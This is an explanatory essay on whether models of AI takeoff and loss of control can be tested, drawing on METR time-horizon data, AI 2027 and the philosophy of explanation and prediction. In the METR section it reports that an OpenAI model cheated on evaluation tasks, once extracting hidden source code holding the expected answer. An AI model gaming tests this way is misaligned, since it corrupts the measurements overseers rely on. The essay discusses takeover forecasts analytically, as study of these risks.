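# Explanation and Prediction in Models of AI Takeoff and Loss of Control

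## What are models of AI takeoff and loss of control, and why can their forecasts not yet be checked?

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Models of takeoff describe how quickly AI capabilities might grow once AI systems do much of the work of AI research. Models of loss of control describe how people might lose the ability to reliably direct, correct or stop the AI systems they have built. The two subjects overlap because a fast takeoff would leave little time to notice that people were losing control and to respond. Economists, philosophers and forecasters have built such models, and their central forecasts concern events that have never happened.

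### Three kinds of model

Some models are systems of equations adapted from the economics of growth. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model a loop in which more capable AI leads to better algorithms, which in turn make AI more capable. Their rough estimate is that, for this loop to keep speeding up while staff and computing power stay fixed, each one-unit gain on an index of AI capability would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They put the actual increase at around 9 per cent.

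Other models multiply probabilities. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, for instance, split the path to an AI catastrophe into six steps, gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied them. Small disagreements about each step compound. Five steps at 80 per cent each give 33 per cent, while five at 60 per cent give under 8. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* presents a related but more elaborate model, a network in which each node stands for a disputed hypothesis, such as whether further gains in intelligence get steeply harder, and each link represents how one answer bears on another. The network's final outputs are likelihoods for various kinds of failure.

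Narrative scenarios lay out a sequence of events from the present to some outcome. The best known is AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. It describes a few years of AI development in dated episodes, up to superintelligence and what follows it. In practice, forecasters also combine different forms of model. Kokotajlo's group, for example, supported its scenario with a quantitative model of timelines.

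### Forecasts, projections and tests

The target of a model is the real system or process that its makers want it to represent, which here is the future of AI research and the companies and governments around it. A forecast is an unconditional claim about what will happen in the target and when, often with a probability. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a forecast Kokotajlo made in November 2026, that it "seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". An intelligence explosion is runaway growth in AI capability. A conditional projection is a claim about what would happen if stated inputs took stated values. The blogger thezvi offers something close to one in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, where he writes that, if nobody acts to slow AI down, he would be surprised if AI research were not at least close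 to fully automated by the end of 2028.

Calibrating a model means choosing parameter values so that its output fits existing data. (Forecasters use the word differently, calling a forecaster well calibrated if their "70 per cent" events happen about 70 per cent of the time.) Validating a model means checking its output against outcomes that nobody used to build it. A hindcast is a run of the model over past years. The modeller starts it with, say, the chips, staff and algorithms of 2019 and checks whether it reproduces what followed. If the modeller calibrated the model on those same years, a good hindcast does little to validate it, because the model has already been tuned to fit them.

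### Why the outcomes come too late

If a weather forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain on a hundred different days, we can check the forecasts by counting the wet days. We can't check forecasts of takeoff this way, because it has no precedent and will happen at most once. Several companies might go through it at about the same time, but they would hardly count as independent trials because they would share chips, methods and former colleagues.

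A single outcome gives some evidence about which of two forecasts is better. Suppose one forecaster gives takeoff by a certain date a 60 per cent chance and another gives it 10 per cent. If takeoff happens by then, the evidence favours the first forecaster by six to one. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the second by 0.9 to 0.4, or a little over two to one. That is weak evidence for choosing between two very different views, and it arrives only once the date has passed. If the forecasts were about loss of control, the evidence for the higher estimate would come from the event that people wanted the forecast to help them avoid.

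The models also have to work outside the range of their data. Every measurement so far comes from a time when people did AI research with AI help, but a takeoff model has to describe what comes after that period. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent August to October 2026 inside the AI company Anthropic, and staff there told it that research still advances mainly through AI assistance rather than fully autonomous contributions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The models' parameters may also change before that period ends. Cunningham and colleagues think their figure of 9 per cent has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

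Forecasts about AI are also hard to check because they can influence the people whose actions they predict, whereas a hurricane forecast does not affect the hurricane. thezvi notes that timelines become longer if laboratories or governments agree to limit the pace of development. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, recently predicted that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months, and he called for a pause. If a pause comes and no takeover follows, nobody will be able to tell whether he was mistaken or the pause prevented it. He could restate the forecast as a conditional projection (takeover if nobody pauses), but nobody could test it if a pause happened. A forecast might also speed up development, if a company that believes its rival is a year from takeoff decides to hurry.

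### METR's time horizon and its ceiling

All this would matter less if researchers could track AI capability closely as it grows. Takeoff forecasters rely most on METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A system's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which the system succeeds in half of its attempts. It does not measure how long the system itself runs.

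METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the probability is one half. With $\beta = 1$, a system with a two-hour horizon would succeed on 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour ones. The 2025 paper found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

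Estimates of $h$ become less reliable as $h$ approaches the length of the longest tasks, because the point where the curve crosses one half then depends on a few tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, but few of them are very long. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

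In June METR (2026) ran the suite on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, and ran into a second problem. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The horizon depends on what one does with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
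|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest value is more than twenty times the lowest, and 11,400 hours is over five years of full-time work. METR regarded none of the three as a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not far beyond its competitors, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgment may well have been right, but METR was using the trend in place of a measurement that should have tested it.

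Within its range, some of the measure's results are more reliable than others. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons were much less stable, since a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Equal doublings of the horizon may therefore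 not be equal gains in capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no available measure of AI capability has units of constant size, which leaves it unclear what "exponential improvement" is an improvement in.

METR has since added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports new METR results and describes capabilities as getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays figures from The Information that put the horizon of recent models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about one working week and the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. If these second-hand figures are accurate, the ceiling has risen considerably. Raising it further will be expensive, though. Measuring the human time for a four-month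 task requires experts willing to spend four months on it, and at that doubling time the horizon will have doubled again before they finish. The alternative is to estimate the human time, which METR already does for some tasks.

The update also covered work that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Choosing what to investigate is a large part of research, so a time horizon based on automatically scored tasks may overstate how close AI is to doing research on its own.

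Extrapolating from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year adds more uncertainty. The increase is a factor of 50, or about 5.6 doublings, which would take 20 months at the newer rate and 40 at the seven-month rate. Both estimates assume that growth stays exponential, but METR points out that the early part of a curve that later levels off looks just like an exponential. When such a curve is fitted only to its early part, small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of where it levels off.

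### Open systems

Better instruments would not solve a problem that Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz described in 1994, in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*. They were writing about models of groundwater and similar systems that governments were relying on to decide such things as where to bury nuclear waste. They used "verify" in a strict sense, to mean showing that a model is true. People can do this for a closed system, such as a piece of formal logic, because they have specified everything in it. Natural systems are open. Measurements cover only part of them, the parameters stand in for unknown detail, and influences that the modeller left out can intervene at any time.

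If a model's output disagrees with observation, the main hypothesis or any of the supporting assumptions may therefore be wrong. Even if the output matches, two errors may have cancelled each other, or a quite different model may fit the same data equally well. The system may also change after the observations end, so a model that matched the past may not match the future.

They argued that observations can confirm a model by degrees, with confirmation growing with the number and variety of successful tests. They disliked the word "validated" because readers take it to mean "true", whereas a model that passes validation in the sense defined above is only partially confirmed. They thought such models were mainly useful as heuristics, for challenging existing ideas, exploring what would follow from different assumptions, and finding out where more data would help.

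The argument applies at least as well to AI research as to aquifers, since export rules, lawsuits and elections can all affect the research from outside. But it does not distinguish takeoff models from weather models, which also represent an open system. People sensibly rely on weather models because the models have passed an enormous number of tests on days much like the ones they forecast. Takeoff models are harder to rely on because they have passed very few tests, and none under the conditions that matter most.

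### What remains open to checking

Some tests can be done now. A modeller can change an assumption, run the model again and see whether the conclusion still holds. Researchers can also estimate one part of a model separately. For example, Cunningham and colleagues base the 9 per cent in their growth equations on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. Anyone with better data can replace that figure and compare the result with the threshold of 15 per cent.

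Many scenarios and timelines also imply claims about what AI systems will do in the next quarter or year. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some relevant figures. It estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks that take four to eight. The success rate of nearly one half on the shorter tasks suggests that the agents' horizon on OpenAI's own work is about two to four hours, perhaps a tenth of the one-week horizon (in working time) that Faisal cites for METR's tasks.

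Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the forecasts are already wrong. He finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80 per cent success grew far more slowly from June to October than either AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's chart implied. His data cover only four months of one company's estimates, and the tasks and scoring differ from METR's. Still, his comparison tests an assumption that many takeoff forecasts depend on, that progress on benchmark tasks carries over to real research at about the same rate.

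The models' inputs can be checked in principle, but often only by the companies that hold the data. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances their AI systems produce. METR tried to gather some of this information during its stay at Anthropic. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae reports that METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outside readers largely have to trust METR's estimate. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was proprietary and could have helped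 competitors speed up their own research.

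## Can a model explain without predicting, or predict without explaining?

Someone whose takeoff model gets the date wrong could still defend it as an explanation of how AI progress speeds up. Whether the defence works depends on how explanation is related to prediction, and the most influential account of that relation leaves it little room. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, argued that explanations and predictions in science have the same logical form:

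$$\frac{C_1, \dots, C_k \qquad L_1, \dots, L_r}{E}$$

Each $C$ states a particular condition, each $L$ states a general law, and $E$ describes the event. $E$ must follow deductively from the conditions and laws, and the deduction must require at least one of the laws. The premises must also be testable and true.

Hempel and Oppenheim give the example of a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury column dips briefly before it rises, because the glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room inside it. The heat then reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does. Anyone who knew these facts and the laws of thermal expansion could have deduced the dip beforehand. Hempel and Oppenheim call this argument an explanation if we already know that the event has happened and a prediction if we make the argument before the event.

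In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel (1965) split what philosophers call the symmetry thesis into two claims. The first is that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction if we had known its premises in time. The second is that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. He defended the first claim and left the second open.

### Predictions that do not explain

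A falling barometer is a good sign of rain. We can combine the fall with a generalisation about barometers to deduce that rain is coming. But the barometer is a very poor explanation of the weather, as Douglas (2009) points out in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*. Low air pressure causes both the falling reading and the rain.

Hempel discussed a similar case from medicine. Koplik spots, which are small whitish spots inside the cheeks, appear early in measles, so a doctor who sees them can predict a fever, but the spots don't explain it. Hempel suggested that this might be because no genuine law connects the two, since a small local dose of the virus might produce the spots without the disease. The same reply works for the barometer. If we put it in a jar and pump out the air, the reading falls and no rain follows.

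The reply does not work for the flagpole, another standard counterexample. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow on level ground. Given the sun's position and the fact that light travels in straight lines, we can deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height, or the pole's height from the shadow's length. Both deductions use the same law, but only the deduction from pole to shadow explains anything. Sawing a metre off the pole shortens the shadow, but the pole stays the same height when the shadow shortens towards noon. An explanation has to follow the direction in which one thing depends on another, and Hempel's schema doesn't require that.

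Some predictions use no law, or none that anybody has stated. A long record of coin tosses gives good grounds for predicting the share of heads in the next thousand, but it doesn't explain that share. Hempel thought this case depended on an unsettled dispute about inductive reasoning, because if the prediction tacitly assumes a statistical law about the tosses, that law could also help to explain them. Similarly, the past doublings in METR's time-horizon trend give forecasters some reason to expect another, but they don't explain why the doublings happen, so they are little help in working out what would stop them.

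Even a sophisticated scientific model may predict without explaining. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's equations for the nerve impulse draw on basic laws of physics and chemistry, and neuroscientists can derive many electrical features of neurons from them. But the philosopher Carl Craver denies that the equations explain the impulse, because they don't accurately describe the underlying mechanism, as Bokulich (2017) recounts in *Models and Explanation*. Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, holds that a model conveys explanatory information only when it describes the structures in the world that account for the phenomenon. Bokulich's own test is more tolerant of idealised models. She requires a model to capture correctly how the outcome would have differed under other conditions, and the modeller to justify the range of cases in which we can trust it. The length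 of the flagpole's shadow fails both tests as an explanation of the pole's height.

### Explanations that do not predict

The philosopher Michael Scriven disputed the claim that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction. His best-known example is paresis, a disease that only people with syphilis develop, and only a few of them. Scriven argued that a patient's earlier syphilis explains his paresis, even though we would rightly have predicted that he wouldn't develop it. Hempel replied that a necessary condition for an event doesn't generally explain it. Only people who buy a ticket can win the Irish sweepstakes, but buying a ticket doesn't explain why someone won.

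Hempel seems right that syphilis doesn't explain why this patient developed paresis when most people with syphilis don't. His reply seems less convincing if the question is why the patient developed paresis and his uninfected brother didn't. Syphilis does explain that difference, which may be all the patient's doctor wanted to know.

Scriven also argued that evolutionary biology explains without predicting. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin similarly argued that biologists accept Darwin's theory as a powerful explanation, although nobody has used it to predict the appearance of a new species. Hempel replied by distinguishing the story of evolution from the theory of mutation and natural selection. The story records that dinosaurs appeared and later died out, but does not explain why. To explain the extinction, we would need the theory and many facts about the dinosaurs' bodies, surroundings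 and competitors. Hempel argued that if we had enough of those facts to explain the extinction, we could also have predicted it, at least with some probability.

Another of Scriven's cases is a bridge that collapses from metal fatigue. Investigators rule out an excessive load and external damage, and they find signs of fatigue. But their only evidence that the fatigue was severe enough to cause the collapse is the collapse itself. Hempel called such explanations self-evidencing and accepted them as legitimate. He argued that they still fit his claim because it is conditional. If the investigators had known how severe the fatigue was, they could have predicted the collapse, and a better test might one day measure that severity in advance.

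This saves the symmetry thesis for explanations but makes it less useful for forecasting. An explanation can meet Hempel's standard even if nobody could have had the information needed to use it in advance. Economists might one day explain a takeoff by saying that the returns to AI research were high enough to sustain it, and their main evidence that the returns were high enough might be that the takeoff happened.

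### When a truer model predicts worse

So far the trouble has come from missing laws, causes or facts. The statistician Galit Shmueli described one that remains even when the modeller has the right causes. In *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010), she distinguishes modelling that tests a causal theory from modelling that aims at accurate predictions of new cases. The two aims can favour different models, because the expected squared error of a prediction has three parts, which *Predictive Non-equilibrium Social Science* (2013) also sets out:

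$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{noise} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Noise is variation that no model could remove. Bias is error from using the wrong model, and variance is error from estimating the model on limited data. Someone testing a theory mainly wants to keep bias low, while a forecaster wants the lowest total error from all three.

Suppose a training course raises workers' test scores by 0.1 points, and a researcher with a small sample estimates the effect with a standard error of 0.3. She wants to predict the score of a new worker who has taken the course, and she knows the average score without the course exactly. If she includes the course in her model, her prediction has no bias, but the uncertain estimate adds $0.3^2 = 0.09$ to the expected squared error. If she leaves it out, she adds no variance, and the bias adds only $0.1^2 = 0.01$. With a noise variance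 of 1, the totals are 1.09 and 1.01, so she predicts slightly better with the model that omits a real cause.

This is because her estimate of the effect is poor. If its errors are normally distributed, she will get the sign wrong about 37 per cent of the time and conclude that the course does harm. With nine times as much data, the standard error would fall to 0.1 and the two models would predict equally well. With more data than that, the truer model would predict better. Shmueli quotes Michael Hagerty and V. Srinivasan, who warn researchers not to infer that a model is truer because it predicts better.

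Takeoff models face a similar trade-off. The feedback from AI to AI research may still be fairly weak, and nobody has measured it well. A forecaster who ignores it and extends the recent trend might therefore do better over the next few months than one who models it. But the feedback may grow stronger. If the effect in the example grew from 0.1 to 0.6 and the standard error stayed at 0.3, omitting it would add 0.36 to the expected squared error, while including it would still add 0.09. Accurate short-run forecasts from a trend are therefore weak evidence that the feedback won't matter later.

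Predictive success still matters for explanation. *Prediction can be safely used as a proxy for explanation* (2022) argues that a model that predicts badly is more likely to have missed or misrepresented something about the process that produced the data. The full title limits the claim to models that are "causally consistent". A limit like this is needed because a good predictor can have the causes wrong, as the barometer shows. It makes more sense to compare models by their predictions once we have other reasons to accept their causal structure.

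### Epstein's argument and two replies

Modellers of social systems had a version of the same dispute. Joshua Epstein builds agent-based models, simulations in which many software individuals interact under simple rules. In *Why Model?*, Epstein (2008) complained that people assume any model must be meant to predict, and he listed sixteen other purposes, including explaining, guiding data collection, bracketing the plausible outcomes and finding the core uncertainties. He argued that plate tectonics explains earthquakes but doesn't let us predict when and where they will strike. He said the same of electrostatics, which explains lightning but doesn't let us predict the next bolt, and of evolution, which explains how species arise although we can't predict next year's flu strain.

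Thompson and Derr (2009), in *Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict*, replied that each theory explains exactly as much as it predicts. Plate tectonics explains why earthquakes are common in some regions and predicts that they will remain common there. It doesn't predict that an earthquake of a certain strength will strike a certain town on a certain day, or explain why one does.

Thompson and Derr also argued that simple models make predictions that the models' critics overlook. Their example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which agents of two colours live on a grid and move if they are unhappy with the mix of their neighbours. Segregation can result even if every agent would be content in a mixed neighbourhood, because the few who are isolated move away. Thompson and Derr noted a surprising implication, that integrated neighbourhoods should contain many intolerant people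 trying to leave, while segregated ones should contain many tolerant people. They suspected that research would confirm this but did not test it. Without such a test, the model gives only a how-possibly explanation, an account of how segregation could come about.

Troitzsch (2009), in *Not All Explanations Predict Satisfactorily, and Not All Good Predictions Explain*, thought that the two sides were using "predict" differently. The word can mean saying what kinds of behaviour a type of system could show under given conditions, what kind of behaviour a particular system will show in the near future, or what state that system will reach, exactly or within a range. Troitzsch argued that a good explanation always lets us predict in the first sense, and perhaps in the second, but often not in the third.

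Troitzsch's example is a simulated stock market. The modeller can explain a simulated crash completely, because she can inspect what every simulated trader knows and wants. She could not forecast a real crash in the same way, even if her model were right about how markets work, because she can't give it the knowledge and intentions of every real trader. Conversely, Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses very accurately with a model now known to be wrong. Troitzsch concluded that the symmetry thesis holds in logic but not in practice.

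Cunningham and colleagues' growth equations give a threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, but to name a year we would also need a good estimate of the actual feedback and forecasts of spending, chips and much else. The equations might be right about which kinds of growth are possible and still be nearly useless for judging whether takeoff will come in 2028 or 2035. But by Thompson and Derr's point, if takeoff came in 2035, a model that couldn't have given us reason to expect it then rather than in 2028 wouldn't explain why it came then either.

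### Predictions as tests

Douglas requires an explanation to help us make further predictions, which we can then use to test it. She drops the requirement that it could have predicted the event it explains. For example, astronomers used Newton's laws to explain the planets' paths, and when Uranus strayed from its predicted path, they inferred that another planet, Neptune, was pulling on it. Mercury strayed too, but in that case the error was in the laws. Both times, the explanation helped astronomers decide where to look, and the failed prediction showed that something in the explanation had to change.

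She contrasts this with Kipling's story of how the leopard got its spots, which describes a causal process but from which nobody can draw a successful prediction. She also cites the philosopher J. D. Trout, who argues that hindsight and overconfidence alone can produce a sense of understanding. A detailed account of how AI takes over may give readers that sense whether or not the account is good, so the feeling is poor evidence for it.

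Douglas counts a claim as a prediction if the person making it doesn't yet know the answer, even if the claim isn't about the future. A modeller could therefore also test a takeoff model by predicting figures that AI companies have recorded but not published, such as how much extra research they got from their last increase in computing power. She prefers such tests to fitting data that the modeller already has, since someone who knows the answer can adjust the theory to reach it.

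Cleland argues in *Prediction and explanation in historical natural science* that scientists who study particular past events often accept a hypothesis without any successful prediction from it, and rarely reject one because a prediction failed. The predictions in such work are usually too vague to test a hypothesis well. This is a fair objection to making prediction the test of all science, but it does little to defend takeoff models, because a takeoff that hasn't happened has left no traces to study in the way that geologists study the rocks and fossils left by an extinction.

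How much a test matters also depends on the model's purpose. Researchers in social simulation distinguish at least seven purposes: prediction, explanation, description, theoretical exploration, illustration, analogy and social learning (helping a group reach a shared understanding). Only prediction, explanation and description require a definite link to observed evidence. A modeller who uses a model for a new purpose has to justify it again. For example, if she built it to explore what follows from some assumptions, she can check whether the equations have those consequences, but this doesn't show that the model can forecast a date.

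The philosopher Wendy Parker, who has written about climate models, defends a general version of this idea. She argues that we should assess whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose rather than how accurate it is overall. A good match with past data counts in a model's favour only to the extent that we would expect it from a model adequate for that purpose. For example, matching the planet's average temperature is better evidence that a model can project global warming than that it can project rainfall in one valley.

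### Past climate projections

Climate science provides an unusually good example of researchers separating a forecast from the mechanism behind it. *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared global temperature projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the temperatures that followed. Each projection combined a model of how the climate responds to greenhouse gases and other influences with an assumption about how those influences would change, which depended largely on what people would choose to emit.

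In the direct comparison, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with the observed warming, according to Skeptical Science. Four projected too much warming and three too little. But in nearly half of the projections, the assumed inputs differed significantly from what had happened, so the researchers also compared the change in temperature divided by the change in radiative forcing. Radiative forcing is the imbalance in the Earth's energy caused by greenhouse gases and other influences, measured in watts per square metre. *Simply put* (2023) reports that 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations by this measure, while two showed too strong a response and one too weak.

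Some made-up numbers show why this works. Suppose a modeller assumed that forcing would rise by 0.6 watts per square metre in a decade and projected 0.3 degrees of warming, but forcing rose by only 0.4 and the temperature by 0.2 degrees. The forecast was 50 per cent too high, but the model had the correct response of 0.5 degrees per watt per square metre. Another modeller who assumed a forcing of 0.2 and a response of one degree would have forecast the temperature perfectly. If we judged the two models by their forecasts alone, we would pick the second, even though its response was twice as strong as the real one.

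The second comparison applies Hempel's conditional claim. The researchers asked, in effect, whether the models would have given the right answer if the modellers had known the inputs. *How Computational Models Predict* (2013) lists the common objection that nobody can test computational models' predictions because they are conditional. The comparison also answers this objection, because we can test a conditional projection once we can observe the inputs.

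A correction of this kind could excuse any failed forecast. The researchers guarded against that by using estimates of the actual forcing that did not depend on the models they were testing, and by applying the same comparison to all 17 projections, three of which still failed. The method also relies on the fact that temperature rises roughly in proportion to forcing, so we can learn something about one emissions path from the ratio for another.

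RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, concluded that the results should increase our confidence that current models are right "for mostly the right reasons". The study supports that, though it tests the climate's overall response and not every process that contributes to it. Two models might represent clouds quite differently and still give the same ratio.

The same test would be harder to run on a takeoff model. Even if AI companies released the figures, researchers would have to decide what counts as an input. If a model assumes a growth rate for computing power, they can reasonably substitute the true figure and judge the rest of the model. But some takeoff models include a loop in which better AI attracts more investment, which pays for more computing power, so the growth of computing power is part of the mechanism. If the investment never came, substituting the true figure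 would hide the failure the test was meant to find. Since AI progress may also speed up sharply as feedback grows, a ratio measured at today's level might be a poor guide to the response during a takeoff.

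## What can a model explain about an event that has not happened?

An explanation normally accounts for something that has happened. In Hempel and Oppenheim's schema, the conclusion describes an event that has already occurred, so a future takeoff does not qualify. If takeoff never happens, nobody will have explained it, however good their model was, just as nobody can explain why Napoleon won at Waterloo, because he lost.

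Takeoff modellers can still explain why a conditional holds, such as Cunningham and colleagues' claim that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if the feedback passed their threshold. That claim is true or false today, and modellers can explain it by showing how the feedback loop works. They can also explain why an outcome is not ruled out, which matters if someone has claimed that it is. Finally, they can explain a present trend, such as the doublings in METR's time horizon. That trend has already been observed, but explaining it bears on takeoff only if the same causes keep working.

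Economists and biologists often begin without an observed fact to explain, too. *Explanations in search of observations* (Sugden, 2011) describes modellers who build an imaginary world in which some mechanism produces a regularity. They then suggest that a similar regularity may exist in the real world and that, if it does, their model would explain it. They give little guidance about where to look. Still, economists can search for the regularity now, whereas takeoff modellers have to wait for the event to happen.

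### Two readings of "how possibly"

William Dray, a philosopher of history, introduced the idea of a how-possibly explanation in the 1950s. He thought historians often explain how something could have happened at all, and that such an explanation is complete once it shows that the event "need not have caused surprise". Suppose a chronicle puts a king in York at dawn and in London, 200 miles away, the next evening. A historian can remove the reason for doubting the chronicle by pointing out that the road had relays of fresh horses. She hasn't shown that the king had to make the journey, or even that he used the horses.

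Later philosophers disagreed about what a how-possibly explanation is, as Bokulich recounts. Robert Brandon, who wrote about evolutionary biology, called an explanation how-possibly if at least one of its conditions is speculative. As biologists find evidence for those conditions, it moves by degrees towards a how-actually explanation, an account of how something actually came about. Patrick Forber replied that the two differ in kind. For Forber, how-possibly explanations answer questions about what natural selection could produce, either in general or in one species given its biology. Which process did produce a trait is a different question, and a how-actually explanation answers it.

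Verreault-Julien (2018), in *How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?*, also treats the difference as one between actuality and possibility. In symbols:

$$\text{how-actually: } p \text{ because } q \qquad\qquad \text{how-possibly: } \Diamond\,(p \text{ because } q)$$

Here $p$ is the thing explained, $q$ is what explains it, and the diamond means "it is possible that". Either claim can be true or false, and a model provides evidence for it.

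On Brandon's reading, nobody can finish explaining takeoff until after it has happened, so every takeoff model is part of an explanation that may never exist. On Verreault-Julien's, a modeller could finish now by showing that takeoff could come about because of a certain feedback. She could be right even if it never did, but she would be claiming much less than someone who explained an actual takeoff. *Three conceptions of explaining how possibly* identifies another variety, a partial explanation that establishes a mechanism by which something could be, and was, produced. This variety cannot explain a future event because it requires the event to have happened.

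Bokulich argues that adding detail to a how-possibly explanation does not turn it into a how-actually one. Her example is tiger bush, vegetation that grows in regular stripes in dry regions such as southwest Niger. The stripes appear with many kinds of plant and soil, and the shape of the ground does not explain them. She found that the more abstractly scientists describe the mechanism, the more easily they can establish that it is the real one, and that they are usually less sure of any particular detailed version. The same explanation can therefore be how-actually in outline and how-possibly in its details. If she is right, a scenario that describes takeoff month by month is no closer to a how-actually explanation than a vaguer one, and probably further away.

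### Mechanisms and mechanism sketches

In 2000 the philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver defined a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. In a toilet cistern, the entities include a float and a valve. When the tank empties, the float sinks and opens the valve, and water flows in and lifts the float until the valve shuts. The organisation matters as much as the parts, because a float that isn't connected to the valve can't open or shut it.

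A mechanism sketch leaves gaps. For example, saying that "something" refills the tank when it empties names a part only by its job. Craver warned that scientists can hide such gaps behind verbs like "process" and "encode". The phrase "AI does the research" could also hide a gap, because research includes choosing questions, running experiments and interpreting the results, and AI might be able to do only some of these.

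Craver also ranked models by how well they explain. Aydinonat's *The puzzle of model-based explanation* gives a version of this ranking in which the lowest models only describe a phenomenon. Above them are how-possibly models, which are loosely constrained conjectures about the mechanism, and then how-plausibly models, which fit better with what we already know. At the top are how-actually models, which describe the mechanism that actually produces the phenomenon.

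A sketch has gaps, as a vague description of your bathroom cistern would. A how-possibly model can be complete and still not describe a real mechanism, like a full design for a cistern that nobody has built. Takeoff models can have both problems. Their makers can fill the gaps and check the parts that already exist, which might turn a model into a how-plausibly model. But nobody can check it against the mechanism that produced takeoff, because takeoff hasn't happened.

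### Schelling's coins

Philosophers have tested most of these ideas on Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which Thompson and Derr used against Epstein. Sugden (2000), in *Credible Worlds*, describes the version Schelling published in 1978, which readers could try at home with a roll of dimes and a roll of pennies. The reader scatters the coins over an eight-by-eight grid, at most one to a square, leaving some squares empty. A coin's neighbours are the coins on adjacent squares, including diagonally. A coin counts as content if at least a third of its neighbours are of its own kind. Whenever the reader finds a discontented coin, the reader moves it to the nearest empty square where it would be content, even if this makes other coins discontented, and continues until every coin is content.

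The coins have a very strong tendency to form separate clusters of dimes and pennies. Sugden repeated the exercise with a computer program and got the same result.

One move can force others because it changes two neighbourhoods. A coin must move when fewer than a third of its neighbours match it. A dime with eight neighbours, three of them dimes, can stay, because 37.5 per cent match. If one of those three leaves, only two of the remaining seven match, or 29 per cent, and the dime must move too. If the departing dime settles beside a penny with six neighbours, two of them pennies, the penny's share of matching neighbours also drops, from exactly a third to two out of seven, and it must move as well.

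A mixed board can be stable. If the two kinds of coin alternate like the colours of a chessboard, each coin away from the edge has four neighbours of its own kind out of eight. Even a corner coin has one out of three, which is enough for it to stay, so nothing moves. But if someone removes the coin diagonal to a corner, the corner coin has no neighbours of its own kind and has to be moved. Enough such disturbances can set off a chain of moves that leaves the coins clustered by kind.

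Schelling's model is a counterexample to the idea that sharp segregation must result from deliberate policy or a strong wish to live apart. Schelling made the modest claim that we can at least persuade ourselves that "certain mechanisms could work".

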